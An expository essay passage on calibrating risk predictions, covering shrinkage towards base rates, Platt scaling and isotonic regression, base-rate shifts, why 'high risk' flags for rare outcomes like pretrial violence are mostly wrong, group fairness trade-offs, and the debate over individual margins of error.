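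Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, points out that Kelley's formula assumes a straight-line relation between true and observed scores, and that this assumption conflicts with some traditional assumptions of test theory. The conflict matters to the person being scored. Among all the people who scored 80, the average true score is 71, so the formula is right about them as a group. But if someone whose true score is 80 took the test a hundred times, her observed scores would average 80 and Kelley's estimates would average 71. Shrinkage minimizes error across everyone with the same result, but it systematically underrates people whose true scores are exceptionally high.

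### What people do without the formula

Without guidance, people barely move their predictions towards the base rate. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave volunteers short descriptions of college freshmen, supposedly written by a counsellor. Some volunteers judged how impressive each description was, as a percentile. Others predicted the percentile rank of each student's grades at the end of the year. The predictions should have varied much less than the impressions, because a short description can't determine a year's grades. When the descriptions were five adjectives long, the standard deviation was 24.0 points for predictions and 25.7 for impressions. When they were paragraph-long reports, it was 21.4 and 22.2. Neither difference was statistically significant.

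In another experiment, three groups predicted grade averages from the same list of percentile scores. The first group believed the scores were percentiles for the grades themselves, so it only had to convert them, and its predictions had a spread of .91 grade points. The second believed the scores came from a test of mental concentration whose results varied with mood and sleep, yet its predictions were almost as spread out (.87). The third believed the scores measured sense of humour, and its predictions had a smaller spread of .69. Even that spread would be right only if humour correlated about .70 with grades, a stronger correlation than school grades and the SAT have when combined.

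These were small experiments with volunteers who had nothing at stake. The Israeli army's officer selection board provides stronger evidence. Its experienced assessors watched candidates for several days and then predicted their final grades in officer school. In more than 200 cases, the predicted grades had almost the same distribution as the real ones, except that the assessors predicted too few failures. The assessors knew that their predictions correlated with the grades at only about .20 to .40, so the predictions should have been only 20 to 40% as spread out as the grades.

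The software therefore has to move the prediction towards the base rate itself, because a developer can't expect a recruiter who sees "95th percentile" to work out the 76th in her head. This is especially important for tools that learn to imitate human raters. Their output is an impression of the applicant, and a recruiter who reads it as a forecast makes the same mistake as the volunteers.

### Calibrating yes-or-no predictions

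For arrest or default, calibration is the equivalent of multiplying by the validity coefficient. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer freezes the model, takes past cases it wasn't trained on, and fits a curve that converts the model's probabilities into better ones. The two classic methods for fitting the curve are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

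Platt scaling works best on log-odds. The odds of an event with an 80% chance are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number. The method fits two numbers, A and B:

new log-odds = A × old log-odds + B

A controls how far apart the predictions are, and B moves them all up or down. Suppose a model gives some people a 10% chance of default and others 90%, but 25% of the first group and 75% of the second default. Setting A to ½ and B to 0 corrects this exactly. This is the same kind of shrinkage as before, but towards 50%. The invented tool from the first section had a different fault: its predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% corresponded to actual rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. Keeping A at 1 and setting B to −1.39, which divides everyone's odds by four, changes those predictions to 6%, 20% and 50%.

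Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it as a flexible form of sorting people into bins, with boundaries based on the data. Suppose four equally large bands of borrowers, from lowest score to highest, have default rates of 10%, 25%, 20% and 40%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those bands and predicts a 22.5% risk for both.

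According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling can work with fewer cases but is inaccurate if the true curve doesn't have the shape it assumes, while isotonic regression can fit any rising curve but overfits small samples. For example, if the five highest-scoring borrowers in a small sample all defaulted, isotonic regression will give the next borrower who scores as high a 100% chance of default, which no lender should believe.

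Large comparisons disagree about how much Platt scaling and isotonic regression help. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 kinds of model. Platt scaling improved log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, in 49.8% of cases, and both Platt scaling and isotonic regression could make already strong models worse. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked Platt scaling on log-odds among the three best methods for yes-or-no outcomes. They also found that ordinary isotonic regression performed worse than a smoothed version.

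Some of the conflict may come from how researchers set up the methods. In experiments by Berta and colleagues, one set of models did worse with Platt scaling than with no calibration when the scaling was applied to raw probabilities instead of log-odds. Manokhin and Grønhaug had to hold back some cases for calibration, which left fewer for training and could explain part of the harm. Even Berta and colleagues found that, for older kinds of model on tabular data, no method improved much on the original predictions. A developer should compare the predictions before and after calibration on cases used for neither training nor calibration, and keep the originals if they do better.

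### When the base rate changes

Calibration holds for the population that supplied the cases. Suppose a lender trained its model in a region where 20% of borrowers default and now opens in one where 5% do. The model gives a new applicant a 40% risk. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction, which is easiest to follow in odds:

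new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

A 40% risk equals odds of .67. The base-rate odds are .25 in the old region and .053 in the new one, so the applicant's odds become .67 × .053 ÷ .25, or .14. That is a risk of about 12%, less than a third of the uncorrected 40%.

People neglect this correction too. Kahneman and Tversky told volunteers that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first case and 55% in the second. By the formula above, someone who answers 50% in the first case should answer 84% in the second. The volunteers correctly answered 30% and 70% when they had no description, but a description written to contain nothing relevant moved their answers to 50% in both cases.

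The correction works only if, as Saerens and colleagues assume, defaulters in the new region look like defaulters in the old one, people who repay look like people who repaid, and only the proportions differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the mix of people changes but each person's probability stays the same. Suppose the new region has fewer defaults because its residents carry less debt, and the model already uses debt. An applicant there with heavy debts still has a 40% risk. Cutting her estimate to 12% would understate that risk, because other residents' lower debts don't reduce it.

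The condition makes most sense when the outcome produces the evidence, as a disease produces symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather as a case where it makes no sense, because today's air pressure leads to tomorrow's rain. Screening data include both kinds of evidence. Heavy debt helps cause default, while a missed payment may be an early symptom of trouble already under way.

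Once a lender knows the default rate in the new region, it can roughly check whether its predictions need correcting. If the uncorrected predictions for that region already average 5%, the same as the actual rate, the model has accounted for the difference and needs no correction. If they average 15%, something not recorded in the applicants' files is keeping defaults down, and the lender needs to lower the predictions, though not necessarily by the same factor for everyone.

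In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, 15.6% of which ended in default, and tested them on loans from 2016, 23.3% of which did. The models ranked borrowers as well as before, with AUCs of .62 to .66, but their probabilities were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Adding the same amount to every borrower's log-odds, chosen to match the 2016 default rate, cut the average error to between 0.5 and 3 points.

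That repair used hindsight, because a lender in 2016 would not have known the default rate until the loans had run their course. The data also left out loans whose outcome was still open, so some of the apparent rise in defaults may come from which loans had been settled. Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell how much.

Saerens and colleagues also give a method for when the base rate is unknown. It starts from the old rate, corrects every prediction, takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. In a test on artificial data where the true rate was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and the corrected model still classified more cases correctly than the uncorrected one. The procedure can also make the probabilities less accurate. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which moved models for recognizing emotions in text between datasets,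 found that correcting with known rates cut the excess error in the probabilities from .112 to .055, while estimating the rates from unlabelled text raised it to .122. A lender or court would do better to collect a modest sample of local outcomes than to infer the base rate from the scores.

Moving a prediction towards the base rate adds no information about the person, so it can't fix a bad flag. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested models that classify mass-shooting risk. In the data source where the models had failed, correcting to the true base rates recovered none of the "very high" cases.

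### Whose average?

Each applicant so far has had one obvious average to shrink towards, but the 21-year-old defendant belongs to several groups, each with its own arrest rate, including defendants in his county, men, 21-year-olds and people with a pending charge. The group chosen should come from the same place and a recent period, and the outcome should have the same definition. Narrower groups are more relevant but supply fewer past cases. It is harder to decide whether to use groups such as race or sex.

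Kelley's formula shrinks each person's score towards their group's average, so two people with the same score can get different estimates. Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test with a reliability of .80. One comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. Their estimates are 76 and 74. If the reliability is only .30, the estimates are 66 and 59. The gap between the estimates for two people with equal scores is always (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages.

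The estimates that use group averages are more accurate. If the two groups are equally large and scores within each have a standard deviation of 10, the typical error is 4.0 points, compared with 4.1 when everyone's estimate shrinks towards a shared average. At a reliability of .30, it is 4.6 compared with 5.5. Using group membership therefore improves accuracy only slightly when the test is reliable. It helps most when the test is least reliable, which is also when people from different groups with the same score get the most different estimates.

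In addition to citing accuracy, supporters of using the group can point out that ignoring it sometimes hurts its members. For example, 800 men and 200 women might have the same risk score, but the police might later arrest 45% of the men and 30% of the women. A tool that gives all 1,000 defendants the overall figure of 42% is calibrated for them as a whole, but it overstates each woman's risk by 12 percentage points. Judges who rely on it may detain women they would have released if given an accurate figure.

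The applicant who scored 80 can object that she did just as well as her rival but gets a lower estimate because of other people's results. She can't change her group's average, which may also reflect how society has treated the group. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, lists unequal school resources and teacher quality among the causes of gaps in test scores. It argues that a gap should prompt a search for bias but does not by itself prove that a test is unfair. That is a reasonable defence of the test, but it doesn't justify marking a student down a second time for the schools her group attended. If colleges turn such students away, the group's average also has less chance to rise. Arrest rates have a further problem because they partly measure where the police patrol.

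Some adjustments for group membership are also mistakes, because a difference in average outcomes alone doesn't justify an adjustment. Suppose two groups differ by .50 standard deviations in test scores and by .21 in job performance, and the test's validity (the correlation between scores and performance) is .42 within each group. The score gap then accounts for the whole performance gap (.42 × .50 = .21), and people with equal scores have equal predicted performance regardless of group. An employer who lowers the prediction for members of the lower-scoring group counts the same difference twice.

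Testers can check whether the group still matters by measuring calibration within groups, here separately for women and for men. The tool for the 1,000 defendants fails this check. Its developers could report separate figures for men and women, which would repair the calibration but treat people with equal scores differently. Or they could look for facts about the defendants that explain the gap. If the women mostly faced less serious charges, for example, a tool that used the seriousness of the charge would give lower figures to anyone facing a minor charge, whether a woman or a man. Using such facts is better, because the figure then depends on the defendant's own case instead of his or her sex. If there are none, someone has to choose, without a formula to settle it, between a figure known to be wrong for women and one that depends on sex.

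Passing the check doesn't prove fair treatment either. A lender could assign every applicant the default rate of their neighbourhood and be perfectly calibrated within each neighbourhood, while ignoring everything the applicants themselves had done. Thin credit files produce a milder version of this, because predictions shrink more towards the average when the lender knows less about the borrower. To help a reliable payer with a thin file, the lender needs more evidence about him, such as a record of rent paid on time.

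## Why most "high risk" flags for rare outcomes are wrong

Shrinkage can lower a probability from 50% to 12%, but it can't adjust a flag, because a flag has no number. A "high risk" label looks the same whether half of the people who get it later have the outcome or only one in ten. The violence flag on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one such label. The 21-year-old defendant didn't get it. If the next defendant does and the judge releases him, the police will probably not arrest him for violence before his case ends, because such arrests are rare.

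### From the base rate to the hit rate

Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and the police later arrest 30 of them for violence, a base rate of 3%. If a tool had flagged 40% of those 30 people and 9% of the other 970, it would have made 12 correct flags and 87 wrong ones. Only 12% of its flags would have been right, even though it was more than four times as likely to flag people who were later arrested for violence as people who weren't.

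The share of flags that turn out right is the positive predictive value. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags (its sensitivity), and q for the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (its false positive rate). Bayes' theorem then gives

positive predictive value = sπ ÷ (sπ + q(1 − π))

The ratio s/q is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who won't. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a simpler version:

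odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π)

For a flag to be right half the time, those odds must equal 1, so the likelihood ratio must be (1 − π)/π. At a base rate of 3%, that is 97/3, or about 32. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this old result from medical testing to pretrial detention. It puts the base rate for violent re-arrest before trial at 2 to 5% in most American jurisdictions, and the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6.

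His main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. The data come from Broward County, Florida, where journalists obtained the scores for ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS flagged as "high risk" for violence 39.6% of the people who were later violent and 9.2% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The base rate was 17.3%, because the definition of violence was broader and the follow-up lasted two years. At that base rate, 47% of the flags were right. The table shows what share would be right with the same likelihood ratio where violence is rarer.

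| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for half the flags to be right | Needed for three-quarters | Flags that are right at a ratio of 4.3 | Flagged people per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward) | 4.8 | 14 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 12% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 99 | 297 | 4% | 24 |

Pollanen calls the number of flagged people per correct flag the "number needed to detain". The term comes from psychiatry. *Number needed to detain* (Fleminger, 1997) suggested that doctors use it to explain why they had not detained a patient who later committed an offence. In Fleminger's example, a test correctly flags nine of the ten patients who will be violent. In a high-security hospital it flags 14 people in total, or 1.6 for each offence prevented. In general psychiatry it flags 68, or 7.6 for each offence prevented. The measure assumes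 that detaining someone prevents the offence.

Even the 47% for Broward is probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the journalists had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. The file for general reoffending therefore had 44% too many reoffenders. Removing the extra reoffenders lowered the base rate from 45% to 36% and the share of correct flags from 61% to 52%. The false positive rate stayed the same, and the sensitivity barely changed. The violence file has the same fault. If it also has 44% too many reoffenders, the base rate for violence was nearer 13% and about 38% of the flags were correct.

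### The violence flag in use

One old dataset from Florida is weak evidence for a claim about all current tools, but results for the PSA support the same conclusion. In 4.8% of the felony cases that Severson and Ferguson followed in Bernalillo County, the defendant faced a new violent charge before the case closed. The tool flagged the defendant in 17% of cases. A new violent charge followed in 8.7% of those cases and 4.0% of the others, which implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. In Harris County, Texas, the figures were 10.2% with the flag and 3.6% without it, according to APPR's *PSA Research*.

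The flag can fairly be read as "higher risk than usual", since flagged defendants were two or three times as likely as others to face a new violent charge. But "high risk" is a strange name for a group in which about nine in ten people faced no new violent charge.

Some counties have base rates of violence above Pollanen's range. APPR lists 7% in Fulton County, Georgia, and 8.3% in Pierce County, Washington. At 8.3%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 is right 28% of the time, and it would need a ratio of 11 to be right half the time.

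Even a much stronger tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the outcome is rare enough. OxMIV is a web calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. It flags 62% of those who later commit such a crime and 6% of those who don't, a likelihood ratio of about 10. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* reports that only 11% of its flags are right. Those figures imply a base rate of about 1%.

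### Why recalibration and a good AUC don't help

Recalibration changes the probabilities but not the order of the people. Suppose a tool flags everyone who scores 8 or more, and recalibration turns a score of 8 into a probability of 9%. Flagging everyone at 9% or above selects the same defendants as before, so the tool's sensitivity, false positive rate, likelihood ratio and share of correct flags stay the same. Pollanen proves this for any conversion in which a higher score always gives a higher probability. Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring scores, but that doesn't separate people any better.

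Recalibration is still worth doing, because a judge who sees 9% knows something that "high risk" hides.

Moving the cut-off changes the likelihood ratio. ProPublica counted both "medium" and "high" COMPAS scores as flags, which gave a ratio of 1.9 for violence. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the company behind COMPAS objected that including the medium scores inflated the false positive rate. Pollanen's figure of 4.3 is for the "high risk" flag, and its stricter cut-off probably explains much of the difference. So his range of 2 to 6 describes the cut-offs people use, and a tool could exceed it by flagging fewer people.

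A cut-off high enough to give a likelihood ratio of 32 would flag very few people. Suppose the tool has an AUC of .70, and scores follow bell curves of equal width for people who will be violent and people who won't. That cut-off would then catch only about one in 50,000 of the people who go on to be violent. The exact number depends heavily on the assumed bell curves, but no court would have reason to buy a tool for a flag this rare.

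The AUC doesn't depend on how rare an outcome is, because it measures how often a person who has the outcome scores higher than a person who doesn't. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well for any new offence and for violence, with scores of 63.6% and 65.1% on a measure closely related to the AUC. The likelihood ratios were also nearly equal, at 1.94 and 1.89. But 61% of the flags for any new offence were right, compared with only 20% of the flags for violence, because the base rates were 45% and 11%. If a validation study reports only an AUC, a judge can't tell from it that the violence flag is wrong more often.

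### Heavier policing and weaker flags

Many pretrial tools count entries in a person's record, such as earlier arrests and pending charges. People in heavily policed areas have more of these entries, even if they will never be violent. Pollanen argues that this makes a flag less accurate for people in those areas, however well developers build the tool.

He shows this with a simplified model of two groups that commit violence at the same rate, one of which is heavily policed. A tool checks each person for several independent yes-or-no risk markers and flags anyone who has enough of them. People who will be violent have the same chance of each marker in both groups, but among everyone else the markers are more common in the heavily policed group. The tool then catches the same share of violent people in each group but wrongly flags a larger share of the others in the heavily policed one. Its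 likelihood ratio and the share of its flags that are right are therefore both lower in that group. As the tool adds markers, the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates grows exponentially.

Pollanen's numerical example uses ten markers, which he allows to be moderately correlated, and a 3% base rate of violence. Among people who won't be violent, each marker appears in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed group. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group, and flags are right 64% of the time in the first and 11% in the second. If heavier policing also gives violent people more markers, the gap in how often flags are right shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold.

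The direction of this result is convincing, but the size isn't, because a sixfold gap requires a flag that works extremely well for at least one group. In the lightly policed group, the imaginary tool has a likelihood ratio of 57, about ten times the best that Pollanen attributes to real tools.

Real data support only part of the argument. In Broward County, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and the violence flag's false positive rate was 2.9 times as high for them (14.2% against 4.9%). That fits the model, but a higher false positive rate doesn't by itself mean that a larger share of the flags are wrong. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) showed that the base rate, the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) and the two error rates constrain one another, so two groups with different base rates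 but the same positive predictive value generally must have different error rates.

With ProPublica's looser cut-off, the likelihood ratio for violence was lower for Black defendants, at 1.62 against 2.03. But 21% of the violence flags for Black defendants were right, compared with 17% of those for white defendants, because Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of violent re-arrest. That higher rate may reflect a real difference in violence or the same heavy policing that added to their criminal records, and arrest data can't separate the two. In Bernalillo County, the violence flag had an AUC of .53 for Black defendants, close to guessing, and .59 for white defendants. With only 1,690 Black defendants in the study, that difference could be due to chance.

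### The people whom judges detained

All these hit rates come from released defendants. If judges detained the most dangerous people, the flag may have been right about many of them, but nobody saw what they would have done if released. Pollanen considers this the best objection to his analysis.

He replies that the true base rate may well be higher than the recorded one, and wrongly concludes that his analysis is conservative. A higher base rate would lower the likelihood ratio a flag needs, so he would have overstated how good a tool must be. His better reply is that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, far above what current tools achieve.

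He also argues that if the detained people were so dangerous, judges were already finding them without the algorithm. This is less persuasive, because in a court that uses the algorithm, its flag may have helped the judge find them.

A simpler check is to calculate how many of the detained people would have to be violent for the flag to be right half the time. Suppose a court flags 100 defendants, detains 40 and releases 60. If 8.7% of those released face a new violent charge, as in Bernalillo County, that is about five people. Even if all 40 detained people would have been violent, the flag would have been right about only 45 of the 100. If the court instead detains 60 and releases 40, about 47 of the 60 would have to be violent. The unseen outcomes can therefore bring the flag's accuracy up to half only where judges detain most flagged people and the great majority of those detained would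 have been violent.

### Common outcomes

Flags for common outcomes are right much more often. Pollanen puts the base rate for any re-arrest at 20 to 30%, and at those rates a flag needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 to 4 to be right half the time. In Pennington County, where the base rate is 37%, a ratio of 1.7 is enough. Current tools can reach these ratios. Even after Barenstein's correction, 52% of COMPAS's flags for any new offence were correct.

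A tool that correctly predicts "any re-arrest" half the time is less useful than it seems, because courts usually justify detention by the danger a person poses, and "any re-arrest" includes arrests for shoplifting. Its predictions give little information about the risk of violence.

The same arithmetic applies to lenders and employers. If 20% of borrowers default, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 4 to be right half the time. If 5% default, it needs a ratio of 19. If an employer screens applicants for something that 1% of employees do, such as stealing from the till, the flag needs a ratio of 99.

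### When it makes sense to act on an 11% risk

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. Suppose a lender loses $8,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $1,000 when one repays. If it lends to nine people who each have an 11% risk of default, on average about eight repay and one defaults, so the lender roughly breaks even. It should turn down anyone riskier than that, even though most of the people it turns down would have repaid.

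For detention, write p for the chance of a violent offence, M for the harm of an offence that the court failed to prevent, and N for the harm of detaining someone who would not have offended. Detention does more good than harm if

p × M > (1 − p) × N

which is the same as

p > N ÷ (N + M)

If a missed offence and a needless detention are equally bad, the cut-off for detaining someone is a 50% chance that they will offend. If a missed offence is eight times as bad, the cut-off is 1/9, or 11%. That is also the share of flags that are correct when the base rate is 3% and the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who weighs the mistakes this way can accept all of Pollanen's arithmetic and still detain people on such a flag. Pollanen uses 50% as a benchmark, by analogy with "more likely than not" in civil law, and doesn't propose it as a rule.

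In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Stevenson and Mayson also count the harm to every detainee, including those who would have offended, because the law forbids punishing people before trial. On that view, a month in jail is justified only if it prevents, on average, at least one crime as serious as an aggravated assault.

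No tool comes close to that. In a study that Stevenson and Mayson cite, defendants in the highest COMPAS risk group had a 2.5% chance of a violent re-arrest within a month, so a court would have to jail forty of them for a month to prevent one such re-arrest. Their calculation also includes the length of detention, which the number needed to detain leaves out. If nine people are each held for six months, they lose four and a half years in total.

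The survey isn't conclusive. Murder is far worse than aggravated assault, so a small chance of murder could justify more detention than these figures suggest. Stevenson and Mayson also have a strong intuition that someone credibly accused of threatening another person has less claim to equal concern than the person threatened, though they find this hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. But anyone who detains people on an 11% risk relies on some such ratio and should be willing to state it.

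To weigh a missed offence against a needless detention, the judge needs the individual defendant's probability, but the 11% is an average over everyone with the flag. Suppose that 70 of 100 flagged defendants have a 6% risk and the other 30 have a 23% risk, which still averages 11%. A judge who considers a missed offence eight times as bad as a needless detention should detain the 30 and release the 70, but all 100 have the same label.

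The right cut-off also depends on what the court might do. Suppose weekly phone calls prevent one in ten violent offences, and the nuisance of the calls is a thousandth as bad as an offence. The calls are then worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1%, including the typical unflagged defendant in Bernalillo County, whose risk is 4%. The PSA flags anyone who scores 5 or 6 on its six-point violence scale, whether the judge is considering phone calls or detention. A judge who is given the defendant's probability of violence can use a different cut-off for each measure.

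## Whether one person's probability has a margin of error

A judge who gets a probability instead of a flag will want to know how precise it is. Suppose the court's records contain 400 earlier defendants with the 21-year-old's scores, and the police later arrested 180 of them, or 45%. A different 400 would have produced a slightly different share, so the tool can report a 95% confidence interval, here 40% to 50%. That interval describes people with his scores. Since 2007, psychologists and statisticians have argued over whether the man himself has a second, far wider margin of error. The statisticians, who say he doesn't, have the stronger case. But his 45% is still less certain than the interval suggests, because another equally accurate tool might have given him 35%.

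### One person in a formula for groups

Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, examined two tools that predict violence. One of them, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), sorts people into nine categories. Its developers built it from the records of 618 patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. For each category, Hart and colleagues calculated a confidence interval with a formula that E. B. Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people reoffended, the 95% interval is

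(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval narrows toward p as n grows. Hart and colleagues first set n to the actual number of people in each category. Then, to get a margin of error for one person, they kept p the same and set n to 1.

| VRAG category | People | Share violent again within ten years | 95% interval for the group | Interval with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
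| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

With n = 1, the margins of error for even categories 2 and 8 mostly overlap. Hart and colleagues concluded that the tools' estimates for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

Hart and colleagues explained the method with a card game. A player draws one card from an ordinary deck and wins unless it is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 74 to 76% over 10,000 deals, 66 to 82% over 100 deals, and 12 to 99% for a single deal. They took the single-deal interval to mean that the player can't be confident of winning or losing the next deal.

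The player indeed can't be confident, but only because the outcome is uncertain. Anyone who knows the deck knows that the chance is exactly 75%. The formula treats uncertainty about the outcome as uncertainty about the probability. It would also give the 21-year-old an interval of 4 to 93%, even if his 45% were based on ten million past cases.

### The replies

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, pointed out that n in Wilson's formula is the number of people used to calculate the proportion. If the 35% came from 116 people, a calculation with n = 1 is meaningless. They also asked what "individual risk" could refer to when we know only a man's category.

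Mossman (2015) made the case again in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, with a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies, some minted in Denver and the rest in Philadelphia. Each evening their brother draws pennies from the jars and puts them back, and the sisters trade tickets that pay $1 if the next penny is from Denver. After 111 draws from one jar, 19 of them Denver pennies, one sister values a ticket for that jar at about 17 cents. If she named a higher price, her sister could profit by selling to her, and at a lower price, by buying from her. She can set the price without knowing which penny will come out next.

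Mossman took the numbers of draws and Denver pennies for each jar from the VRAG data. Anyone who accepts that the sisters can use past draws to decide what to pay for one ticket has accepted that group data can guide a decision about one case. He compares the card game's interval of 12 to 99% to what a player would calculate after forgetting everything about decks, drawing one card, and somehow learning that it was one-quarter diamond.

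Hart and colleagues admitted, as they had in the original article, that their use of the formula was improvised, but they did not think this made the tools acceptable. They argued that if their intervals were wrong, the margin of error for an individual was unknown or incalculable, which is no better in a courtroom. In 2013 Hart and Cooke tried a more standard method, logistic regression, on 90 sex offenders. The intervals were again so wide that the researchers could hardly distinguish one offender's risk from another's.

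Imrey and Dawid (2014) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that those intervals were wide because the model used four variables and was fitted to data with only 16 reoffenders. The intervals were ordinary intervals for groups of people with the same scores, and they would have narrowed with more data.

Imrey and Dawid agree that a truly individual margin of error can't be calculated, and they show why with two imaginary populations. In one, every offender has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of offenders are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. For two people picked at random from either population, the chance is 36% that both reoffend, 48% that only one does, and 16% that neither does. Even a larger sample can't show whether people in a category share one risk or have very different ones, as long as each person supplies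 only one outcome.

A doctor can estimate one patient's risk of migraines or epileptic seizures more precisely, because the patient has many of them and her own record shows how often they come, whereas a court can't release the same man repeatedly to see how often he offends. This limit applies to a psychiatrist's judgement as much as to a formula, so a court that insisted on a narrow margin of error for each person would have to give up every kind of risk assessment.

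Several of Hart and colleagues' complaints still hold. Small categories give poor estimates. If all nine people in a category were violent, that does not establish a risk of 100%, and a tool that reports that figure without its interval of 70 to 100% is misleading. Imrey and Dawid narrow the interval for category 8 from 58–88% to 66–80%, but only by assuming that risk rises smoothly from one category to the next. Hart and colleagues are also right that a tool with a dozen items leaves out facts that matter. Mossman agrees that professionals should consider those facts, but says they must show that their adjustments improve on the tool's figure.

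### What "his risk" refers to

Imrey and Dawid call a figure like the defendant's 45% an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate in a group of people who resemble him in certain ways. Whether he also has an individual risk, one that belongs to him alone, depends on what a probability is. Dawid (2018) examines the possible answers in *On Individual Risk* and finds problems with all of them.

If a probability is the share of successes in an endless series of identical trials, it makes sense for a coin but not for one man's next six months, which happen only once. Some philosophers say that a single event has its own propensity, as a lump of arsenic has a propensity to kill whoever eats it. Dawid objects that this gives hardly any guidance on measuring the propensity, except by going back to frequencies. A probability can also be the odds at which someone with certain information would bet.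 That definition works for single events, but it makes the 45% a description of the bettor's judgment rather than a property of the defendant.

Using the frequency in a group raises the question of which group. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his own record in other exams or from other students' record in statistics. Both estimates are sensible, but they will usually differ. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. We discussed it earlier as a practical choice of base rate, but it also means that "Karl's risk" has no single meaning until someone specifies which facts it takes into account.

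Adding facts about Karl doesn't obviously lead to a true value for his probability. Each new fact shrinks the group of people who match him, until it contains only him. Dawid sees little evidence that the group's rate would approach a fixed value as the group shrinks.

Dawid makes more progress by starting from the forecasts and testing them against what happens. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated overall, but her forecasts for the days after rain are too high, because it never rains on those days. A more demanding test checks her forecasts on every subset of days that she could have picked out with the information she had. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This gives "the risk" a fairly definite meaning, relative to a stated body of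 information.

The right figure depends on the information available. Suppose half of the defendants with the 21-year-old's scores have a steady job, and the arrest rate is 35% for them and 55% for the others. A tool without data on jobs is correct to report 45%. If the judge knows that the 21-year-old has a steady job, 35% is the better figure, but the 45% wasn't a mistake. Even if his future were already fixed, 45% would still be the right figure for someone who knew only his scores.

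"He has a 45% risk" leaves out the group and the outcome that the figure describes, which "of people with these nine facts on file, 45% had a new arrest" includes. Dawid thinks a court might reasonably use only a few simple facts, because forecasts that use less information are easier to test. The defendant could then appeal on the ground that the tool had ignored something important about him.

### When only the average counts

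Estimation uncertainty and model uncertainty are real, but for a single decision with fixed stakes, a decision-maker only needs to get the average of the person's plausible probabilities right.

Suppose a lender has two applicants, Ana and Ben, each with an estimated 10% risk of default. The lender has seen thousands of borrowers like Ana and is sure of her 10%. Ben's file is unusual, and his risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. As before, a default costs $8,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000. Ana's loan has an expected profit of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $8,000, or $100. Ben's has an expected profit of $820 if his risk is 2% and −$620 if it is 18%, which also averages $100, so the lender should lend to both.

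This works because expected profit is a straight-line function of the risk. If G is the gain from a repaid loan, L the loss from a default, and m the average of the values that p might have, then

average of [(1 − p)G − pL] = (1 − m)G − mL

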